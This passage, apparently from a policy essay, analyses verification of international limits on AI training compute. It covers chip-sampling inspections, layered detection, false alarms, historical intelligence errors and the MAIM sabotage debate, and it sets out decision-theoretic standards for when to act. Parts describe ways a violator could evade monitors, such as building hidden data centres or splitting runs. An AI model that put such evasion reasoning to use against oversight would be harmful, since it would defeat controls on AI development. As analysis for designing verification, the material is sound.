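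The required sample size depends on the share of chips involved. If the same 1,000 chips were hidden among 10 million, a 90% chance of detection would require a sample of about 23,000. Splitting a run between several companies would therefore help a violator if inspectors audited only one of them, so Shavit proposes sampling from all operators as a single pool. Running for longer on fewer chips would hardly help, because inspectors would have more rounds in which to sample each chip. Shavit calculates that stretching a run to 100 times its length would reduce the chance of detection by less than 5%.

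Fingerprints from before a run crossed the legal limit don't prove a violation, since the operator could have stopped there. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least twice the limit. It also covers only chips on the verifier's list, because inspectors can't sample a chip they don't know exists.

Sampling reduces missed violations but creates more chances of a false accusation. If 1 in 1,000 inspections of untampered chips wrongly found tampering, an honest operator with 230 inspections would have a 21% chance of at least one false finding. A single finding of tampering should therefore lead to a second examination of the same chip, preferably by another team.

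Shavit estimated the staff needed to police a limit of about 10²⁵ FLOP across 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number of inspectors needed grows in proportion to the world's computing power and shrinks as the limit rises. With the 200 million H100-equivalents in the Plan A scenario and the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft treaty, the same method would need about 15,000 inspectors.

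### Six layers and the weakest route

Baker and colleagues propose combining six largely independent layers of verification. Each layer is a set of methods that could, if fully developed, check every part of an agreement.

| Layer | What the verifier does | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Reads signed records of what each chip ran | Observes the work directly | Hard to secure; might require replacing millions of chips |
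| Network taps | Compares data passing between chips with the declared work | Some versions fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Measures power and similar signals, and re-runs some declared work | Fits existing chips | Imprecise, with unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Gives staff protected ways to report violations, perhaps with rewards | Needs little new technology | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
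| Interviews | Questions staff and looks for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Uses spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Can work without the target's cooperation | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

One layer of detection can expose tampering with another. A state that wanted to tamper with its chips would need engineers to design the change and technicians to install it, and any of them might reveal it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a state might confine a violation to a small, closely watched group, and that automation could reduce the number of people needed.

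That possibility weakens the claim that the last three layers are independent. If whistleblowers, interviews and spies each had a 30% chance of exposing a hidden project, together they would have a 66% chance if they were independent. But all three depend partly on how many people know about the project. A government that told few enough people could defeat all three at once, and the combined chance might be little higher than 30%.

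Baker and colleagues also warn that a violator will pick the route least likely to be detected. An operator could lie about its declared work, declare work that breaks the rules and hope nobody notices, run undeclared jobs at a known data centre, or build a hidden one. If the verifier would detect 95% of violations by the first three routes but only 40% of hidden data centres, a violator trying to avoid detection would build a hidden data centre. The overall detection rate would then be 40%, and adding another sensor at the known sites would not raise it. In practice, the hidden route might be too expensive or slow for some violators. Others might combine several violations by different routes, each too small to notice.

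To catch more violators, the verifier has to strengthen checks on the route they would otherwise choose. Even if extra sensors at known sites catch no more violators, they can still clear innocent operators there.

### What to do with an ambiguous finding

A verifier with inconclusive evidence has options between dismissing it and punishing the operator. Baker and colleagues describe a series of responses, each more forceful than the last.

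The first is a request for clarification. An operator accused because of an unusual batch job might settle the matter by producing its records. Research on arms control suggests having a standing commission of experts from both sides handle these requests. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the verifier can begin a focused investigation, for instance by sampling more chips at the suspect site or interviewing more of its staff. The IAEA sometimes responds to unexplained findings by making a nuclear plant count its material again, which is slow and costly. Baker and colleagues see some benefit in that burden because it encourages operators to keep good records.

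The verifier can next use methods too intrusive for routine checks. Automated tests might normally report only whether a site passed or failed, to protect commercial and military secrets. During a dispute, they could release more detail, and eventually inspectors could read the operator's code. The verifier could go further and demand that the operator switch off some or all of its AI chips as a precaution while the investigation continues. That would stop a violation on known chips, but not one at a hidden site.

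The last response is a partial penalty, or a penalty applied with some probability. Without it, an operator could commit a series of violations, each ambiguous enough to escape punishment. Later responses harm an innocent operator more, so they require stronger evidence.

The early steps are useful mainly because they can draw on a different kind of evidence. In the example with a shared cause, 151 innocent sites and 9 violating ones had failed both checks. Suppose inspectors re-ran some of the declared work at all 160 sites, and this third check caught 90% of the remaining violators and wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent sites, regardless of what had caused the sensors' errors. Then 8 violating sites and 1 or 2 innocent ones would still be flagged. Precision would rise from under 6% to 84%, but 2 of the original 10 violators would have escaped detection.

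### When there are more alarms than inspectors

These calculations assume that inspectors follow up every flag. The first check in the two-stage example produced 310 flags. If inspectors had time for only 100 and chose them at random, they would reach about 3 of the 10 violating sites. The sensor's detection rate would still be 99%, but the system would find fewer than a third of the violators because most inspections would go to false positives.

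Inspectors could then catch more violations with a less sensitive detector. Suppose a stricter threshold detected 80% of violations and flagged 0.8% of innocent sites. It would produce 88 flags, and the inspectors could investigate them all, reaching 8 violating sites instead of 3. Investigating the highest-scoring flags first would have a similar effect without discarding the rest, but only if higher scores indicate likelier violations, which they don't with a signature check.

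Shorter inspections would not solve the problem either. Inspectors could visit all 310 sites if they spent a third as long on each, but they would make more mistakes and might accept a convincing excuse.

An alarm that almost never stops is useless, even if it is technically correct. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reports a test of a monitor trained on one kind of declared work but not on idle chips. It was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. The alarm was already sounding when hidden training began in 164 of the 188 episodes, so an inspector would have had no new signal to act on in those cases.

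Raising the threshold to reduce such a monitor's false alarms can make it miss hidden training. Another test used recordings of idle time to help set the threshold, but the monitor still hadn't learned to treat idling as normal. A threshold high enough to stop idle chips from setting off the alarm was also above the scores for hidden training, so the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

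## What does it cost to act against an innocent target?

When further checks fail to settle a case, a verifier may have to act while still in doubt. If the target turns out to be innocent, the damage depends mainly on how severe the response was. Questioning officials wastes their time, while a missile strike can kill people. Mistakes also harm the verifier, because other governments remember them when it makes its next accusation.

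### Questions and inspections

On 16 August 1997, seismometers detected a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic island where Russia has its nuclear test site. Russia had signed the treaty banning nuclear tests the year before. CIA analysts first told senior officials that the tremor came from a nuclear explosion, according to RFE/RL, and American officials asked Russia whether it had violated the treaty. Russia denied it and demanded an apology.

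The tremor had come from beneath the Kara Sea, 130 kilometres from the test site. The suspicion was still understandable, because two accurate observations seemed to support each other. A panel of experts later agreed with the CIA that Russia had been running weapons-related experiments at the site that same month. In its *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997), the CIA announced on 4 November that the event was "almost certainly" not nuclear, but it would not say whether it was an earthquake or some other explosion. The Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) records that Lynn Sykes of Columbia University told reporters that experts in four countries had reached a strong consensus that it was a small earthquake. A commentary in *Nature*, *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty* (1997), judged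 that the technical monitoring had worked very well and that the American agencies could have done better.

The false alarm caused 80 days of doubt and some diplomatic friction. It did little other harm because the United States only asked questions. An AI verifier might feel it had less time, since a site with 100,000 H100s could finish a training run at the compute limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about seven hours.

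Inspecting an innocent target costs more, as the United States learned from the Chinese container ship Yinhe. In July 1993, American intelligence concluded that the ship was carrying two ingredients of poison gas to Iran. John Tkacik, the State Department's chief China analyst at the time, recalled that officials thought the intelligence was "solid gold" (oral history excerpted in van Heijst, 2018, *Spy vs. Spy*). Customs officers in Singapore confirmed that the suspect container was on the ship's manifest, but the containers were packed too tightly for anyone to open it.

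American warships and aircraft followed the Yinhe around the Persian Gulf while diplomats looked for a port that would let it dock for a search. Saudi officials finally led an inspection at Dammam, with Chinese and American experts present. The suspect container held toys and ballpoint pens, and none of the ship's 600 containers held the chemicals. The State Department called the inconvenience "unfortunate" but did not apologise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*.

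Nobody has established what went wrong. Some American officials still believed that the chemicals had been on board and the crew had unloaded or dumped them. But Tkacik recalled that American military attachés watched the ship for all 12 hours it was in Jakarta, and the South China Morning Post's *Yinhe incident shows US bad light* pointed out that the US Navy had kept it under close surveillance. Tkacik could not tell whether China had planted false information or the intelligence was simply wrong.

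China demanded $13 million in damages, but the United States lost more in credibility. The Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* describes how Chinese officials immediately used the mistake to cast doubt on a separate American charge that China had sent missile parts to Pakistan. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, worried that the episode would make everyone "super-cautious". The Wisconsin Project's *China Caught Selling Poison Gas Ingredients to Iran* suggests that the United States may have become reluctant to confront China without conclusive proof. The same article lists people and front companies under sanctions for supplying Chinese chemical ingredients to Iran, so the kind of violation that the United States had wrongly alleged did occur. A false positive can therefore cause later false negatives by making a verifier too timid to pursue real violations.

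Searching a data centre would also expose secrets. An inspector who has read an operator's code or copied a model can't undo the exposure if the operator turns out to be innocent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, suggests using AI inspectors that would examine the code on site and report only whether the operator had complied. The paper describes this idea as speculative. Until something like it exists, rivals have a reason to make accusations just to learn an operator's secrets.

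### Shutdowns and sanctions

The cost of idling chips rises in proportion to their number and the length of the halt. At an illustrative price of $2 per H100 hour, switching off 100,000 of them for a week costs about $34 million. Halts at small sites can also add up to a large total. The earlier example of 10,000 sites produced 306 false flags for each true one. If each innocent site had 1,000 chips and lost a week's work, stopping one violator would waste about $100 million of computing. That figure excludes losses to customers who relied on the chips to run hospitals, banks or software.

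A recent halt gives some idea of how long an interruption can last. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, a leading American AI company, to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July, 19 days later, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Their return does not show that the order was a mistake, so the case should not be counted as a false positive. It is also only a rough guide to the losses from a shutdown, because Anthropic could presumably use the same chips for its other models, whereas an operator whose data centre is shut down loses everything that runs there.

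Sanctions are harder to confine to the suspect. In the dispute over missile parts, the United States restricted trade with parts of China's aerospace industry, which relied on American technology. A coalition that cut off chip sales to a whole country because of one mistaken flag would punish every operator there, including those never flagged.

### Sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues describe "maiming attacks" of increasing severity. A state might begin by corrupting a rival's training data or making its chips fail more often, then move to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and finally to missiles. They favour cyberattacks partly because the early ones are hard to notice. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a victim may blame a bug.

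That secrecy limits the diplomatic damage, but it also hides mistakes. An innocent operator that doesn't know it has been attacked can't protest or produce its records, and the attacker may never learn that it chose the wrong target. If the training run performs badly, the attacker could take the failure as a success for the sabotage. A verifier that relied on covert sabotage would therefore have trouble measuring its false-positive rate.

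The direct loss from one act of sabotage may be modest. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can go back to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. But these limits also make sabotage less useful against a guilty target, and give a worried state a reason to use something more destructive. An attack on a power plant would also cut off electricity to anyone else who depended on it.

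### The Al-Shifa factory

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Thirteen days later the United States fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan and at Al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The CIA had reported that a soil sample taken near the factory contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. Other intelligence linked the factory to Osama bin Laden's money.

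Officials knew before the attack that the evidence had weaknesses. The 9/11 Commission (2004) found that Mary McCarthy, who oversaw intelligence programmes at the White House, had initially warned that the government would need "much better intelligence" before considering any action. Senior State Department officials thought they had independent confirmation, but they and the White House staff were probably relying on the same report. The sample's handling also raised questions. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reports that someone supposedly collected it two months before the attack and a laboratory analysed it a month later, but the government released few other details.

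Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, told the Commission that he had thought about what would happen if the United States spared the factory and terrorists released nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later. Fear of a catastrophic false negative can justify acting on weaker evidence without strengthening that evidence.

Al-Shifa's innocence is still disputed. President Clinton and his senior advisers insisted to the Commission that they had been right, but the Commission reported that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment. Human Rights Watch said that the United States had turned down both a UN investigation and an independent soil analysis. It also thought that earlier allegations about chemical weapons in Sudan deserved an international inquiry. An article in The New York Review of Books argues that testimony in an American court partly corroborates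 the claim that al-Qaeda was involved in making chemical weapons in Khartoum. That claim could be true even if the missiles hit the wrong building.

The factory's owners valued their claim at $50 million or more and got nothing. They alleged that the factory had made over half of the medicines used in Sudan. The D.C. Circuit's *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America* (2010) assumed for the purposes of the appeal that their account was true, but still dismissed the case because courts may not second-guess a president's decision to attack. If the owners were right about the medicines, much of the harm fell on Sudanese patients.

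### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons, and probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found none of this. The WMD Commission's official *Case Study* concluded that the agencies had got almost nothing right except the range of Iraq's missiles.

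Part of the explanation was an earlier mistake in the other direction. After the Gulf War of 1991, the agencies discovered that Iraq had been much closer to a nuclear weapon than they thought. They then reasonably suspected that it was hiding something, but over time the suspicion became a presumption. Analysts in effect required proof that Iraq had no weapons, and some took signs of innocence as signs of successful concealment.

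When Iraq bought aluminium tubes, most intelligence agencies believed they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. But the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story, and so misjudged the likelihood ratio as well as the prior. Iraq would have said the tubes were for rockets whether it was building rockets or hiding centrifuges, so its denial was weak evidence. The matching dimensions, however, were much more probable if the tubes really were for rockets.

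The agencies also counted the same evidence more than once. Nearly all their information about mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Daily briefings on a subject gave the president the impression that more evidence was confirming it, even when every report came from the same source.

A Brown University study estimated that the war had directly killed at least 190,000 people by 2013, including 134,000 Iraqi civilians, and put its cost to the United States at $2.2 trillion. The government had originally expected to spend $50 billion to $60 billion (KCUR, *To Mark 10th Anniversary of Iraq Invasion, Researchers Assess the Cost*, 2013). These costs cannot all be attributed to the intelligence failure. The American government had other reasons for wanting to remove Saddam Hussein, and the war might have killed even more people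 if Iraq had had the weapons. The Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, but that does not show how much those conclusions influenced the decision to invade.

### Two automated accusers

People made the judgements in all four of those cases. In two government benefit systems, software generated the accusations, and penalties followed with little or no human checking.

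Michigan introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013 to detect unemployment benefit fraud. The software compared claimants' reports with other records and treated many discrepancies as fraud. The state then demanded the money back with penalties of up to four times the amount, and took it from wages and tax refunds. By August 2015, MiDAS had made 40,195 fraud findings without human involvement. Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed them and found that about 85% were wrong. In a first review of 22,427 of these findings, the figure had been 93%.

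News reports often called this a 93% error rate, which can lead readers to confuse precision with the false-positive rate. The reviews measured precision, which was about 15% over the whole period. The false-positive rate depends on how many honest claimants the software screened. If it had screened a million of them, the roughly 34,000 wrong findings would mean a false-positive rate of only 3.4%.

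The agency also reviewed 22,589 findings in which an employee had played some part, and 44% of them were wrong. The employees may have reduced the error rate, and they may also have handled clearer cases, but their involvement did not prevent thousands of false accusations.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, relied on a simpler mistake. Welfare payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the government took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If they had correctly claimed benefits while out of work, the calculation would wrongly show an overpayment, even though the tax records were accurate. People who received a letter had to prove that they did not owe the money, often with payslips from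 years earlier.

In November 2019 the Australian government announced it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone, and later that month it conceded in court that one such debt was unlawful. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of those people may have owed something, so the number of unlawful debts is not a count of false positives.

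### How far these cases apply to AI

We cannot estimate an error rate for AI enforcement from these cases. The four disputes between states are famous because the suspicion was wrong or doubtful, and nobody has a matching list of accusations that proved correct. The two benefit systems judged ordinary people using administrative records, so their errors are no guide to how often a power sensor would misclassify running a chatbot as a training run.

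How they failed is more relevant. A search for hidden data centres would rely on informants, satellites and intercepted messages, so two agencies could again mistake one source for two. A verifier that missed one covert project might start treating every innocent explanation as a cover story, as analysts did with Iraq. At known data centres, the danger is closer to Robodebt's. A faulty rule applied to every chip would produce thousands of accusations at once, and operators might have to prove their innocence with records they hadn't expected to need.

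AI operators have advantages over benefit claimants. A large company or a government can hire lawyers and experts and complain loudly, but a target that powerful can also retaliate. A verifier can re-run a suspicious job on its own chips, which was not possible with the Yinhe's voyage.

### Would MAIM turn misreadings into attacks?

The danger of retaliation is central to the dispute over MAIM, under which states sabotage any rival that seems to be making a bid for dominance. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that states can't observe one another well enough for this to be safe. For example, China could stockpile advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, and the United States could mistake this for a sprint towards superintelligence. If American officials then activated their sabotage plans and China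 retaliated, the two countries would be escalating over a project that posed no threat.

Arnold gives several reasons to expect such errors. Chips and data centres are poor indicators of progress, because a new algorithm can matter just as much. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised American policymakers in January 2025 for this reason. Progress may also come too fast for intelligence agencies to confirm what they see, and it may be spread across many laboratories. Spying looks hostile, since an agent who checks on a rival's progress could also steal its methods. Each side may then strike early because it fears the other is about to.

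A mistaken attack becomes more likely as the number of potential attackers grows. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project if any rival considers it an unacceptable risk. In effect, a flag from any one of several detectors would trigger an attack. If five rivals each had a 5% chance per year of mistaking an innocent project for a dangerous one, and their errors were independent, the project would face a 23% chance per year of a mistaken attack. If all five relied on the same misleading evidence, the chance would be closer to 5%, but they might all attack together.

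MIRI starts with the red line, the point at which a state would respond. Deterrence requires a line that rivals can monitor and that a state must cross to do the forbidden thing. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as an example. MIRI objects that AI systems take over research gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. A system built for ordinary programming may also be able to do AI research, and even its developers can't reliably predict its capabilities.

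MIRI also finds the proposal circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections, which would reduce the risk of attacking data centres that merely serve consumers. But a state can't credibly threaten to sabotage a rival for crossing the line unless it can tell whether the rival has crossed it. If only inspections can show this, the state can't use the threat to obtain them. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres. These activities are easier to see, but MIRI acknowledges that banning them would also delay harmless uses of AI.

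Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race to build superintelligence. States that fear a rival's AI will consider sabotage whether or not anyone has a theory about it, and poor visibility will make them misjudge. MAIM would at least add agreed steps of escalation, regular talks and eventually verification. They also deny that red lines must be precise. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. Laws that require people to behave "reasonably" still affect how they behave. Finally, they say most projections have automated research taking months or years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to respond.

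MAIM's defenders are right that abandoning it would not eliminate mistaken attacks. But their examples of useful vagueness don't fit the problem of innocent targets very well. A court hears both sides before deciding what was "reasonable", whereas under MAIM the accuser decides alone. An attack that blacks out a power grid is also obvious when it happens, while a bid for superintelligence might look like a cloud service.

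Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that if a state protects its AI projects against sabotage and refuses to be transparent, its rivals will have ample confirmation of its hostile intentions. This inference could itself produce false positives, because an innocent state that feared a mistaken attack would also have reason to protect its data centres. The evidence would confirm hostility only if aggressive states behaved this way much more often than frightened ones. Hendrycks and Khoja's case is stronger where inspections come first, because a state could then show that it was innocent.

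### Punishing the innocent weakens deterrence

Economists who study courts have found that false positives weaken deterrence rather than strengthen it. *Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error* (Png, 1986) showed that mistaken punishment reduces the incentive to obey the law, because people who obey it can no longer count on being left alone.

Suppose an operator would gain 10 by violating the ban and lose 20 if punished, and the verifier punishes 60% of violators. If it never punishes the innocent, violating yields an average of 10 − 12 = −2, compared with 0 for complying, so the operator complies. Now suppose the verifier also punishes 15% of innocent operators. Complying then yields an average of −3, which is worse than −2, so the threat of punishment no longer deters the operator, even though the verifier still punishes 60% of violators.

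If *d* is the share of violators punished, *f* the share of innocent operators punished, *G* the gain from a violation and *L* the loss from punishment, complying is the better choice when:

*G* < (*d* − *f*) × *L*

Deterrence therefore depends on the difference between the two rates. Applied to the three thresholds in the first example of 200 data centres, with a punishment of 20 for every flag, the rule gives:

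| Threshold | Violators punished | Innocent punished | Difference | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 20% | 80 points | 16 |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 85 points | 17 |
| High | 60% | 0.6% | 59 points | 12 |

The low threshold catches every violator but deters less than the middle one. If an investigation cleared all the innocent operators before anyone punished them, the low threshold would deter the most, because *f* counts only those who are ultimately punished. Being investigated would still make complying less attractive, especially if the investigation exposed secrets or shut the site for weeks.

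A harsher penalty can restore deterrence, but it also does more harm to innocent operators who are punished by mistake. In the example with rates of 60% and 15%, raising the loss from 20 to 23 would make complying worthwhile again. An innocent operator's average loss would then rise from 3 to 3.45, and one that earned less than 3.45 from lawful work would do better to close. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, treats this discouragement of harmless activity as a harm that legal systems must weigh against deterrence. Png proposed subsidising the lawful activity as well as raising the penalty. An AI treaty might do something similar by giving compliant operators cheaper chips or access to shared research.

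No penalty can deter a state that expects the same treatment whether it complies or not, because *d* − *f* is then zero. Mistaken sabotage could therefore undermine MAIM even if it never led to war, because a government that expected to lose its data centres anyway would have less reason to comply. Some governments may have concluded from Iraq that compliance offers no protection, since Iraq was invaded after giving up its weapons. But Iraq had also obstructed inspectors for years, so others could conclude that it was invaded because it failed to prove its innocence. Governments that draw the second conclusion have a reason to be open, but only if they expect inspectors who find nothing to be believed.

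## How sure should an enforcer be before it acts?

An enforcer can use decision theory to choose how sure to be before it acts, by weighing the harm of a wrongful action against the good of a justified one. If it waited for certainty, it would never act, because every sensor and informant can be wrong. But if it acted on every flag, most of its targets would be innocent.

### The break-even probability

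Suppose that, after considering all the evidence, an enforcer puts the probability of a violation at *p*. *C* is the cost of acting against an innocent target, and *B* is the net benefit of acting against a real violator, each compared with leaving the target alone. *B* allows for the damage the action does and for the chance that it fails. Acting is worthwhile on average if:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

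Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

If the benefit of stopping a real violation equals the harm of a wrongful action, the enforcer should act when the probability of a violation is above 50%. If the benefit is 99 times the harm, a probability of 1% is enough, which means accepting up to 99 wrongful actions for each justified one.

The first inequality also says that the odds of a violation must exceed *C*/*B*. Evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, so it is strong enough to act on if:

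likelihood ratio > prior odds against a violation × *C* / *B*

Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, derives this rule for decisions such as whether to license a nuclear power plant. If 1 site in 1,000 is violating the ban, the prior odds against a violation are 999 to 1, and the rule gives:

| Benefit of stopping a violator | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed |
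|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of *C* | 91% | 9,990 |
| Equal to *C* | 50% | 999 |
| 9 times *C* | 10% | 111 |
| 99 times *C* | 1% | 10 |
| 999 times *C* | 0.1% | 1 |

Rahman and Tajdari's detector has a likelihood ratio of about 32, so a flag raises the probability of a violation from 0.1% to 3.1%. That is enough to act on if the benefit of acting on a real violation is 99 times the harm of acting on a false alarm. If the benefit and harm are equal, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 31 times higher.

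In the bottom row, even worthless evidence is enough to justify acting. In Kaplow's medical example, a treatment would save a sick patient's life and do a healthy one little harm, so a doctor should prescribe it even after an uninformative test. The equivalent for data centres would be to shut them all down without looking for violators.

### Comparing a strike with a pause

Each action has its own threshold, because *C* and *B* depend on what the enforcer does. Suppose a temporary pause would do 1 unit of harm to an innocent operator and bring a net benefit of 800 units against a violator, while a missile strike would do 100 units of harm and bring a net benefit of 900. Compared with doing nothing, the pause is worthwhile if the probability of a violation is above 0.12%, and the strike if it is above 10%.

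However, an enforcer that could order a pause should compare the strike with the pause rather than with doing nothing. Choosing the strike over the pause adds only 100 units of benefit if the target is guilty, and 99 units of harm if it is innocent. The strike is therefore the better choice only if the probability of guilt is above about 50%. An official who overlooked the pause would be willing to strike at a fifth of that probability.

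A pause may be impossible at a hidden site in an uncooperative country. The threshold for a strike would then fall back to 10%, even though the evidence was no better. Agreeing on milder options in advance is therefore one way to protect innocent targets from severe responses.

### Capping the false positives

The decision rule requires a base rate and a comparison of the harm done by false positives and by missed violations, and governments may never agree on either. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed an approach in 1933 that needs neither. The enforcer fixes the highest false-positive rate it will tolerate, then catches as many violators as it can within that limit.

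Suppose a sensor gives four kinds of reading:

| Reading | Share of violators | Share of innocent sites | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 50% | 0.1% | 500 |
| High | 30% | 0.9% | 33 |
| Middling | 15% | 9% | 1.7 |
| Low | 5% | 90% | 0.06 |

With a cap of 1%, the enforcer should flag the high and very high readings, which catches 80% of violators. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best policy under any cap is to flag readings in descending order of likelihood ratio until the cap is reached.

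The decision rule ranks the readings in the same order but may use a different cutoff. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it also flags the top two readings if stopping a violator does 99 times as much good as a wrongful action does harm. If it does 9 times as much, the rule flags only the very high readings, and if the good and harm are equal, it flags none.

A cap on the false-positive rate gives every honest operator the same protection, and an auditor can check it using innocent sites alone. But it stays the same when violations become rarer. If only 1 site in 100,000 were in violation, a 1% cap would allow the enforcer to act against 1,000 innocent sites to get an 80% chance of catching the one violator.

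A cap also implies a value judgement, even if nobody states it. In this example, an enforcer that chooses a 1% cap at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 is behaving as though stopping a violator does between 30 and 600 times as much good as a wrongful action does harm. Officials who would reject that valuation should choose another cap.

### Standards of proof in law

Courts have long had to decide how much doubt to accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, scholars who put numbers on legal standards usually take the ordinary civil standard to mean a probability above 50%. They put "clear and convincing evidence" at perhaps 75% to 80% and proof beyond reasonable doubt at 90% or more.

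The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or 91%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, an enforcer using that threshold would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9,990, about 300 times the ratio for Rahman and Tajdari's detector.

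The ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions depends on the cases that reach a court as well as on its threshold for conviction, as DeKay (1996) showed in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*. A 91% threshold therefore does not guarantee ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction, though people often assume it does. Suppose a court with that threshold tries 500 defendants who are each 95% likely to be guilty and 500 who are each 5% likely. It convicts the first group, including about 25 innocent people, and acquits the second, including about 25 guilty ones, so the ratio is one to one. If the defendants in the second group were each 80% likely to be guilty, the court would still acquit them all, and about 400 guilty people would go free, or 16 for each wrongful conviction.

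The 91% figure also leaves out the value of correct decisions. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, reports that scholars who accept Blackstone's ratio but value correct verdicts differently arrive at thresholds from 55% to 95%. One of them, Lillquist, scored a wrongful conviction at −10, a wrongful acquittal at −1, a correct conviction at 1 and a correct acquittal at 0. Convicting rather than acquitting then loses 10 points if the defendant is innocent and gains 2 if the defendant is guilty, so the threshold is 10/12, or 83%.

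Jellema's main subject, preventive detention, is closer to AI enforcement. Some countries detain people to prevent crimes they might commit, and it is unclear how probable the crime must be. Jellema considers a fictional law that allows detention for up to two years. One plausible set of values gave a threshold of about 10%, which seemed far too low, so Jellema revised the values and arrived at about 50%. Revising values in light of the thresholds they produce opens the assumptions to criticism, but it also lets people adjust the numbers until they get the answer they wanted.

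People may not agree on how bad each kind of error is. In one survey that Jellema describes, former psychiatric patients and psychiatrists compared restraining a patient unnecessarily with failing to restrain one who needed it. The median patient thought one unnecessary restraint was as bad as 141 failures, which implies restraining someone only when at least 99% sure that they need it. The median psychiatrist thought one failure was as bad as seven unnecessary restraints, which implies a threshold of 12.5%. AI companies and the governments that feared them might disagree just as sharply, since the companies would suffer most of the false positives and the governments would worry more about missed violations.

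### Why a fixed standard can be the wrong one

Kaplow objects that a fixed probability standard does not account for consequences. A 50% standard gives equal weight to a wrongful action and a missed violation, although one may be hundreds of times more harmful than the other. For example, regulators would not normally license a reactor that was only 51% likely to be safe.

The base rate may not even belong in the rule if the purpose of a penalty is deterrence. Punishing operators on weaker evidence deters some violations, but it also discourages lawful projects whose owners fear a false accusation. Kaplow shows that the penalty is worthwhile if:

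likelihood ratio > (*Chilled* × *Loss*) / (*Deterred* × *Gain*)

*Chilled* and *Deterred* are the numbers of lawful projects and violations that operators would abandon if the chance of punishment rose slightly. *Loss* is the value of one lawful project, and *Gain* is the value of preventing one violation. Suppose a slight rise would stop 50 lawful projects and one violation, and preventing that violation is worth as much as 20 lawful projects. The evidence would then need a likelihood ratio above 2.5, regardless of what share of the accused is guilty.

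An AI enforcer would often aim both to stop the project in front of it and to deter future ones. Kaplow says the two analyses have to be combined in such cases. Kaplow (2012), in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof*, found that the best standard also depends on whether officials watch for violations, investigate particular acts or audit at random. An AI verifier might do all three.

Some people still defend fixed standards because they are predictable and limit the power of officials who might exaggerate a threat. Not everyone accepts, either, that a high probability of guilt is enough for punishment. In a well-known puzzle from legal philosophy, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and nobody can tell which one took no part. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, but most people would not convict any of them on that basis. Some scholars call this reluctance a bias against statistics.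 People might be more willing to lock all 100 in their cells during an investigation, which suggests that a preventive measure may need less evidence about the individual than a penalty does.

### Does a risk of extinction justify acting on slight evidence?

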